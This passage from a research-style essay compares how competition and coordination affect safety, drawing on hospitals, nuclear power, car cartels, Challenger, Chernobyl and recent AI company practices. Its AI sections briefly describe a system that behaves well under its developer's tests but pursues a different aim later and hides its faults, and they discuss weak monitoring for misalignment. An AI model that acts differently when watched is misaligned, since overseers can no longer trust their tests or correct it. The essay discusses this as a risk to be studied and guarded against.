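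Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups rarely published papers and had much less reason to worry about coming first. Their results imply these differences between the most and least promising projects:

| | Universities and companies | Publicly funded consortia |
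|---|---|---|
| Structures that led to a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Time spent on promising projects | 2.5 months less | 2 months more |
| Quality of promising projects | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

If promising proteins are equally hard for both groups, the remaining gap in quality, about 0.4 standard deviations, is due to competition. The consortia chose smaller and less studied proteins, but adjusting for size barely changes the result. On the least promising projects, where scientists had little reason to race, the two groups did work of about the same quality.

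Structures that ended up in a recorded race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, a statistically insignificant difference that fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that recorded races measure this fear poorly because many teams hurry to beat rivals who turn out not to exist. In a survey experiment that supports this explanation, they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, and they planned about 3 percent fewer checks. A larger version, answered by over 8,000 scientists in ten fields including structural biology, gave broadly similar results, though fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and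 people may not behave as they say they would.

Rushed work can still be worthwhile if others can improve it cheaply, but improving a protein structure normally requires new crystals and a new experiment. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, at roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. AI developers can often correct a released model's ordinary faults for much less, but they would have no chance to try again if their first attempt caused a catastrophe.

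The consortia also released their results faster, taking about seven months on average from collecting their data to depositing a structure, compared with 20 months for universities and companies. Much of the difference arose because the consortia seldom stopped to write a paper, but the comparison shows that researchers can care less about being first and still release their results quickly.

### Two kinds of competition between hospitals

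England's National Health Service (NHS) has made its hospitals compete under two sets of rules. From 1991, hospitals could set their own prices, and the local bodies that paid for treatment could choose between hospitals. These buyers could see prices and waiting times but knew little about the quality of care.

*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) measured hospital quality by the share of heart attack patients who died, and competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. Someone having a heart attack can't shop around, so this death rate depends less than most measures on which patients a hospital attracts. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. The paper could therefore test whether hospitals with many neighbours did worse when competition was in force, rather than only comparing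 city hospitals with rural ones.

More competition was associated with more deaths and shorter waits. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals under pressure cut the parts of their service that buyers couldn't observe. According to Hospital Healthcare, a trade news site, the decline outweighed a 7 percent improvement from better technology over the same period.

The second experiment with competition began in 2006, when family doctors had to start offering patients a choice of at least five hospitals. A website showed each hospital's distance and waiting times. Hospitals could no longer win business by charging less, because the NHS paid a fixed amount for each diagnosis. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of a 2013 study by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, reports that patients moved towards hospitals with shorter waits,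 fewer infections and better survival after heart attacks.

Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals with many neighbours to hospitals with few, before and after the change. By 2007, survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. This is a large difference, since about 14 percent of heart attack patients died in those years. Deaths from all causes showed a similar gap, and the more competitive hospitals did not spend detectably more. The American Economic Association suggests better management as one explanation, citing a survey in which hospitals with more competitors tended to be better run.

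An article from the Health Foundation, a British charity, disputes this result because the studies of the 2006 reform relied on routine hospital records. They had to assume that staff identify heart attacks consistently and that the statistics fully correct for how ill the patients were. If competitive hospitals had started recording milder cases as heart attacks, for example, their death rates would have fallen without any improvement in care. The article concludes that competition may have brought a marginal benefit at best. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods for a medical journal and questioned whether it supported a government plan to extend competition.

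The two periods differed in funding as well as pricing rules. NHS budgets grew quickly in the 2000s, which may have made it easier for hospitals to compete on quality. Still, the studies cover the same health service, use the same main measure and share an author, so differences in method are unlikely to explain why they found opposite effects. The simplest explanation is that hospitals competed on whatever won them patients, which was a low price in the 1990s and a good reputation after 2006.

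### Nuclear reactors that lose money when they stop

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, critics expected the owners of nuclear plants to neglect safety, because customers can't choose electricity from safer plants when power from every plant comes through the same wires. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices.

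In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, and also examined workers' radiation exposure. All of these fell at the sold reactors, even though the plants were producing more electricity. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

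The likely reason is that an idle reactor is expensive for a company that sells at market prices. A reactor costs little to run once built. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to operate. Its owner then loses $480,000 for each day the plant is shut down, plus the cost of any repairs. A utility with regulated prices could recover most of its costs from its customers, so a shutdown mattered less. Maintenance that prevents malfunctions also prevents shutdowns, so the new owners had more reason to do it.

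The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The more cautious conclusion is that exposure to the market did not measurably harm safety, which still contradicts the critics' predictions.

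Hausman also qualifies this result. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a very large one. The law caps what owners pay after a major accident, so they have too little incentive to prevent one. Their incentive to avoid shutdowns also depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and an owner whose plant is about to close permanently may skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. The reactors also belonged to an industry body that inspected its own members, so competition was not the only influence on them.

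### Inspectors who want to keep their customers

Some customers prefer less safety. In many American states, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The driver pays for the test and wants to pass, while the pollution from a dirty exhaust harms everyone else. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which suggests why they were lenient.

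Garages with many competitors tend to be in different places from garages with few, and they may test different cars, so competition may not explain the whole gap in pass rates. But one would expect this pattern if drivers choose the garage. Drivers can judge the service well and consider a lenient garage better, so giving them more information about the garages would probably make the problem worse.

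### Airlines with little money

Competition could also reduce safety by leaving firms too poor to afford it. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents and minor incidents, especially the smaller ones. A struggling airline may postpone maintenance, and like the owner of a reactor near closure, it has less to lose from an accident.

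This evidence about competition is indirect, because bad management could cause both an airline's financial losses and its accidents. The United States stopped regulating air fares and routes in 1978, which made the industry much more competitive, yet its accident rate continued to fall. Better aircraft and strict government safety rules may have hidden some harm from competition, but they evidently prevented competition from reversing the trend.

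### When competition harms safety

A simple condition accounts for most of these differences. Suppose a firm can save K by skipping a precaution. Skipping it also lets the firm charge less or finish sooner, which attracts customers worth P. Customers who notice that the precaution is missing leave, which costs the firm V. How many customers move in either direction depends on how easily they can switch, c, which increases with competition. Finally, the missing precaution causes harm that averages D, and the firm bears a share s of it. The firm skips the precaution if

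K + cP > sD + cV.

More competition makes c larger, which pushes the firm towards skipping the precaution if P is greater than V, and towards keeping it if V is greater than P. Suppose skipping the precaution saves the firm 10 and causes harm averaging 140, of which the firm bears a tenth, or 14. Without competition, the firm keeps the precaution because 14 is more than 10. If a lower price would attract customers worth 8 (P) and customers worth only 2 (V) would leave over safety, the firm skips the precaution once c exceeds two thirds, although the harm of 140 far exceeds the saving of 10. If P were 2 and V were 8, no amount of competition would make the firm skip it.

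| Field | What rivals could gain by cutting quality | Did customers or readers penalise lower quality? | Who bore most of the harm | Quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Being first | Weakly | Later researchers | Lower |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Lower prices | Hardly | Patients | Lower |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Little, since prices were fixed | To some extent | Patients | Probably higher |
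| Nuclear power | Lower costs | No | The owner for shutdowns, the public for a disaster | No worse |
| Car inspections | Customers who want a pass | No, they preferred it | The public | Lower |

The nuclear industry shows why the firm's own share of the harm matters. Customers could not penalise an unsafe plant, but market prices made each shutdown more costly to its owner, which raised sD. The protein structures show that visibility helps only if the people who reward a firm act on what they see. Experts can look up a structure's resolution, but a scientist's career depends more on being first than on being accurate, so V stays small.

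The condition was formulated after the evidence was known, and five cases are too few to test it properly. The formula also treats a firm's share of the harm as fixed, although Rose's results suggest that competition can shrink that share by reducing the profits a firm would lose in an accident. Still, the formula helps explain why Huber and colleagues found such different effects across their 45 experiments on competition and moral behaviour, since the experiments rewarded different things.

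### Visible and hidden failures in AI

Customers quickly notice some AI failures. A programmer whose coding assistant keeps introducing bugs can try a rival product the same afternoon, and a law firm that finds invented court cases in its documents may cancel its subscription. For these failures, V is large and switching is easy, so competition should make AI systems more reliable. Tsoy's model of competing firms that use an AI supplier supports the same conclusion for everyday errors.

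Other failures would be invisible to the customer or would harm someone else. A system might behave well whenever its developer tests it and pursue a different aim later, and customers have no way to penalise that failure before it does damage. A system might also help a user plan an attack on people who have never bought an AI product, and that user would have no reason to penalise the developer because he got what he wanted. In some cases V may even be negative, as it was for the garages, because a system that refuses borderline requests annoys many honest customers, who may move to a more permissive rival. The developer would also bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage.

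Everyday errors could become rarer while the risk of a disaster grows. For example, competition might make chatbots more accurate every year while developers spend less time looking for dangers that only long tests can reveal. A good record on everyday errors would then be weak evidence that the risk of a disaster is low. Hausman's assumption that small and large incidents rise and fall together is reasonable for nuclear plants, where poor maintenance causes both, but it is much less certain for an AI system that might hide its faults.

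The hospital reforms suggest that coordination doesn't have to end competition. The NHS fixed prices in 2006 and left hospitals to compete on everything else. A common rule on the pace of AI development would likewise reduce what developers gain by hurrying but leave them free to compete for customers. But removing one form of competition helps safety only if customers can reward developers for being safe. Otherwise developers would probably compete on price or convenience, just as hospitals in the 1990s shortened their waiting lists while unmeasured care got worse.

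Outside tests could make hidden dangers more visible, provided developers don't control the testers. Experience with car inspections suggests that if developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, strict evaluators may lose business to lenient ones. A public body could avoid this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to every developer. It could also publish the results before a system's release, so that large customers such as banks and governments could refuse to buy a system that had failed.

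A regulator with the power to take unsafe AI systems off the market could give developers a strong reason to find faults early, because they would lose income each day their main system was unavailable. Shutdowns had this effect on nuclear plants. The incentive would work best for an established business with steady profits. A company that expects an enormous reward within two years, or one that is running out of money, might accept the risk of a shutdown. The regulator would also have to find a fault before it could act. An alarm or an unplanned shutdown usually reveals a fault at a nuclear plant, but an AI system with a dangerous flaw might keep working perfectly for its customers.

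## Accidents and delays under coordinated control

After an accident, investigators often discover that someone had known about the fault, or a way to fix it, for years. Competition can bring such knowledge into use, because a company with a remedy can sell it and embarrass rivals that have none. When companies agree not to compete, or one organisation does all the work, something else has to bring the knowledge into use. Official records from the car industry, the American space programme and Soviet nuclear power describe cases where it went unused.

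### Car makers who agreed to move together

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In 1955 the American car makers signed an agreement to exchange patents and technical data on pollution controls. The agreement looked like a sensible research consortium, and according to *Time* the federal government encouraged the companies to work together.

But Real (1973), the federal judge who ruled on later lawsuits in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, noted that the companies had also agreed that none of them would announce a finished device or offer it to the public unless all the others consented.

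An agreement to delay fitting a device could suit every company, as invented figures show. Suppose the device costs 10 per car, and a company that fits it while its rival doesn't takes business worth 15 per car from that rival. The first company gains 5 and the rival loses 15, so the rival fits the device too and loses only 10. Competition leaves both companies down 10, while an agreement to wait leaves both at zero. AI developers that cut safety work face the same kind of collective action problem, but the public gains if they escape it, whereas it loses if companies agree to delay the device.

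Few drivers would pay much to clean air that everyone breathes, so the agreement may have mattered more for its effect on regulators, who would have struggled to require a device that no company admitted to having. The Justice Department sued the companies in January 1969. It alleged that executives had called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies eventually installed the controls only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.

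The suit also concerned a simpler device, costing buyers $5 to $10, that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which 14 other states joined, alleged that the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models but agreed in 1961 to wait a year. When the companies announced the later date, Time reported that they had gone "one better" than the government, which had asked for 1964. No company had fitted the device nationwide any earlier, so outsiders had nothing to compare that date with.

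Nobody proved these allegations in court. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a settlement reached in 1969 and recorded that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The companies admitted nothing. In the later lawsuits, the states and cities conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices, and Judge Real dismissed their claims because antitrust law protects competition rather than clean air. The companies argued that they might have achieved less separately. Chrysler also kept to its own approach of modifying the engine instead of adding a device. The terms of the agreement are therefore much clearer than the amount of pollution it caused.

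The 1969 settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential pollution technology. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed that restriction and allowed lawful joint research, but it still banned agreements to delay a device or to stop a company from making its own statement to regulators.

### Diesel cars and the legal minimum

German car makers made a similar arrangement half a century later. Many modern diesel cars spray a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its summary of the case, describes a meeting on 25 June 2009 at which Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. For most makers this meant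 a tank of 8 to 10 litres, which allowed 0.8 to 1 litre of fluid per 1,000 kilometres.

That agreement nearly determined how clean the cars could be. If one company had wanted to use 1.6 litres of fluid per 1,000 kilometres, an 8-litre tank would have run dry after 5,000 kilometres, and the car would have needed a 16-litre tank to reach 10,000. The companies knew that using more fluid could make some models cleaner than the law required in some driving conditions, but they signalled to each other that they would not aim to beat the legal standard.

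The engineers may have seen this as ordinary technical work, since smaller tanks save weight and fuel, and drivers needed somewhere to buy the fluid. But car makers also advertise their environmental performance, as the law firm Portolano notes. A cleaner car could therefore have won customers, and each company now knew that its rivals did not plan to offer one.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies acknowledged their part, but the harm is uncertain. They never adopted a uniform tank, and their tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. BMW maintained in a press release, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (Rebstock, 2021), that the talks had no influence on its products. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains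 that the Commission didn't need to show that the companies had carried out the plan, because the plan's purpose was already illegal. The Commission also did not determine whether the cars cleaned their exhaust better than the law required. The case is good evidence that rivals will agree on a low standard if they can, though it offers only weak evidence that they will stick to it.

Another group of car makers kept to a low standard for longer, though only in their advertising. *Car industry settles competition law case*, a statement by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that manufacturers agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the legal minimum of 85 percent, even when they were. The agreement's stated aim was to "avoid a competitive race". Most of the manufacturers took part from 2002 to 2017, and some challenged others who broke the agreement.

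Competition officials objected to only some of the German companies' joint work. In a letter about the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), they saw no reason to pursue a standard filler neck, jointly developed dosing software, or shared minimum quality requirements for parts. Each company could still set stricter requirements. A similar distinction would make sense for AI developers. They could agree on a minimum set of safety tests and each remain free to do more. But if they agreed that those tests were enough, or that nobody would publish better results, they would remove the reward for doing more. A limit on the pace of capability research is different because it restrains the source of the danger rather than the safety work, though it may be less acceptable under competition law.

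### Challenger: a deadline without a rival

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where seals failed to hold back hot gas.

The pressure on NASA in January 1986 came mostly from its own promises. It planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 and had managed nine in 1985. It competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite customers, but no rival was about to overtake it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the investigators' finding that safety programmes were shrinking while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights grew.

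Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected the joint to close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at the NASA centre that managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A memo in January 1978 warned of "catastrophic failure", and a second followed a year later. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

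Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the Shuttle's second flight it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable, and managers never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the Shuttle. The safe returns may have reassured them too much. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. Even if every launch had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 successes in a row.

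In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals, but the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had the power to waive it and did so six times in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −5°C. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and they presented this concern to NASA in a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, took this as advice to delay and thought the head of the Shuttle programme should be told. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed examining, and decided not to report them higher up.

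In a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the vice president for engineering to put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice, although its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all this.

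That conclusion puts most of the blame on poor communication, and *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre involved, says this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. But the Commission also found that the responsible managers at NASA and Thiokol did not believe the damage to the rings was critical. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had come to see the damage as normal through a long series of small decisions, most of which followed the rules. If she is right, better reporting would have passed the same reassuring judgement to more senior managers. Someone who did not share that judgement, and who had the authority to stop the launch, would have needed to ask why the seals kept burning when they were never supposed to.

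### Chernobyl: a fault the designers knew about

Three months later, a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of its backup power supply. The Soviet government blamed the operators, and foreign experts at first largely accepted its account. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised that view. Its report, *INSAG-7*, still criticised the operators but gave much more weight to the reactor's design and the institutions behind it.

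The operators had let the power fall too low and had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move back in. But the lower part of each rod was graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it displaced at the bottom of the core. Inserting the rods could therefore increase the reactor's power for the first few seconds. The power in this type of reactor also rose as the cooling water boiled, which made the problem worse.

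Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, while testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design organisation told other plants about it and said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. *INSAG-7* describes a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad had also been a warning, but its lessons did not properly reach the people running other plants. Chernobyl's operators did not know that having too few rods in the core could make the shutdown system dangerous.

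In the Soviet Union, few people outside the nuclear establishment could have forced changes to the reactor. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made nuclear weapons, controlled the institute that designed it and, until 1983, housed the nuclear safety inspectorate. The regulator that took over was too weak to resist demands for electricity in a system that rewarded managers for output. Secrecy kept independent scientists from examining the design. After the accident, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type, so the designers could probably have reduced the danger earlier.

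### Power companies that inspect one another

Operators of American nuclear plants had also failed to learn from each other. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had never heard about the earlier incident and made a similar mistake, which led to a partial meltdown.

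The power companies responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend weeks examining a plant and then rate it. INPO circulates incident reports to all its members and shares the ratings with their chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. The decline can't be attributed entirely to INPO, because the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

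Several conditions helped INPO succeed. The companies knew that another serious accident could turn the public against every plant, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The law also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident did more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, and in 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor. The companies' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

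Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that pressure from other companies worked much better once the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had shown that it would act. INPO criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

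The companies also had little to lose by helping each other. Most sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so they did not lose customers by telling another plant about a faulty valve. INPO kept operating after electricity markets arrived in the 1990s, which suggests that an established body of this kind can survive some competition. It may be harder to create one among companies that are already competing for the same customers.

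Inspections by fellow members can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the government had been inspecting the plant for years. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, which probably makes companies more candid but prevents the public from checking the ratings.

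Like the power companies, AI developers could all face severe restrictions after a disaster at one of them. But they compete directly, and they have no mutual insurer and no regulator with a record of shutting down unsafe systems. They would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend weeks examining their training methods. An AI version of INPO would probably have to rely more on permanent inspectors who don't work for any developer.

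### How these failures differ from those of a race

Coordinated organisations can take more time than racing ones, but they have more trouble finding out that they are wrong.

| Failure | How it arises | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests and early release | Developers fear that a rival will arrive first | Compulsory tests before release |
| Suppressed dissent | Managers with a deadline decide which warnings go further | A way to report past those managers to someone who can stop the work |
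| The same fault everywhere | All sites use one design and rely on the same reviewers | A second team with its own design or methods |
| Weak outside comparison | Nobody else publishes or sells a better alternative | Published test results and openings for newcomers |
| Agreement on a low standard | Every member saves money if none does more than the minimum | Freedom to exceed the standard and advertise it |

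The failures caused by competition and those found under coordinated control overlap. Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner in a hurry because Airbus had begun selling a more efficient competitor. Its engineers let one faulty sensor trigger software that pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. That fits the usual picture of a race, but some Boeing employees had also raised concerns internally, and the company did not act on them. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger too early although nobody was racing it, so a fixed deadline can evidently have much the same effect as a competitor. A merged national AI project racing a foreign rival could suffer from both kinds of failure.

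Relying on one design can raise or lower the overall risk, depending on how much damage a single failure can do. Suppose every design has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault. If five teams work independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one design is faulty, but almost no chance that all five are. If everyone uses the same design, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy is faulty. Five designs are better if each failure does limited damage and the other teams can learn from it or take over, but worse if a single failure could ruin everyone. Chernobyl is therefore a good argument for variety in reactors, but a weaker one for having many developers of an AI system that might escape human control.

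These cases can't show whether coordination fails more often than competition does. Official inquiries follow disasters and lawsuits, so they leave out the projects in which a manager listened to the engineer and cancelled the launch. A fair comparison would need a list of coordinated and competing projects with similar technical difficulty and amounts of work, chosen without regard to how they ended. Nobody has such a list for technologies this dangerous. The cases do describe how failures happened in enough detail to help later projects guard against them.

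## How AI companies have competed and tried to coordinate

Most of what outsiders know about safety work inside AI companies comes from former employees, journalists and the companies' own documents. Former employees who speak out are often unhappy, and companies prefer to publish what makes them look careful. The evidence is also much thinner than the records investigators obtained from NASA after the Challenger accident.

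### Time, staff and computing power for safety

Google is an early example of a company that accepted more risk because of a rival. It had built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but had mostly kept them from the public. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard the next month.

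OpenAI's testing periods became shorter. The company spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Employees told the Washington Post that in May 2024 it compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch was stressful but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days instead of months. A person who worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

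OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could well be true. Suppose a team once took 20 weeks to run 1,000 tests by hand, and software now runs 5,000 in a week. The team will still miss any fault that people notice only after using the model for two months. Shorter testing is a sign of hurry, but it doesn't show how much the risk has increased.

Figures on staff and computing power are rarer. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Fortune, the team never received that share. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024. He complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher who left OpenAI wrote that even a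 company that wants to be responsible has competitors that can cut corners to catch up.

Competition may not explain all of this. OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the underlying conflict also drove people away. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so departures from one company can make the decline in safety work across the industry look larger than it is.

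### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Some allow the developer to relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful.

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective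 than the rival.

The reasoning behind these clauses is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 10 percent chance that someone will use AI to carry out a terrible attack. A second unprotected model might add only one percentage point, because most attackers could already use the first. But if each system that might escape human control carries an independent 10 percent risk, a second one raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify weaker safeguards.

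Anthropic changed its policy further in February 2026. It dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

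These documents are some of the best evidence that rivals affect safety decisions, because the companies wrote them and had little reason to exaggerate the effect. However, a clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't show that a company has used it.

In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also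 thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless safety work catches up. Its review doesn't show whether competition is to blame. A company without rivals might have had more time to work on the problem and still not known how to rule out misalignment.

### Have rivals copied good practice?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top." He says this works partly through recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

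Pressure from job candidates could work where customer pressure fails, because experienced researchers know what to ask and companies compete hard to hire them. But the most safety-minded people may gather at one company, leaving fewer at the others to argue for caution.

The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pushing for them. Britain asked the leading companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. California, with Anthropic's support, has since required the largest developers to publish them. The voluntary frameworks probably made the law easier to write, and the law now binds companies that would not have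 followed the others' example.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Both practices require companies to give up much less than delaying a release would. Anthropic says it had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway. OpenAI published its clause about less careful rivals six months after Anthropic published its own, and companies that copy each other's safety policies can also copy the loopholes.

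Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also makes them go faster. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall. That belief depends most on what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which outsiders can't check.

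It is hard to tell how competition has changed AI development over time because there is no coordinated AI industry to compare it with. If a developer cuts the share of computing power it gives to safety from 10 to 5 percent while its total computing power grows tenfold, the amount it gives to safety still grows fivefold. Competition may have reduced the share, but it may also have attracted the investment that paid for the growth. Comparing a company's internal records from just before and just after a rival's surprise release would help separate these effects. Google's response to ChatGPT is one such case, but a reliable estimate of the average effect would require more cases.

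### How much leaks between developers

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint research budgets speed up progress if more than half of each firm's research leaks to its rivals, and slow it down if less than half does. Nobody has measured this share for AI, but how quickly rivals catch up gives a rough idea of it.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published much of its method. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2024 that the best models anyone could download were about a year behind the best private ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated the average gap at about three months.

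Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of the American companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one Apple employee with a pay package of more than $200 million, which suggests that the knowledge is valuable but that some of it is expensive to obtain.

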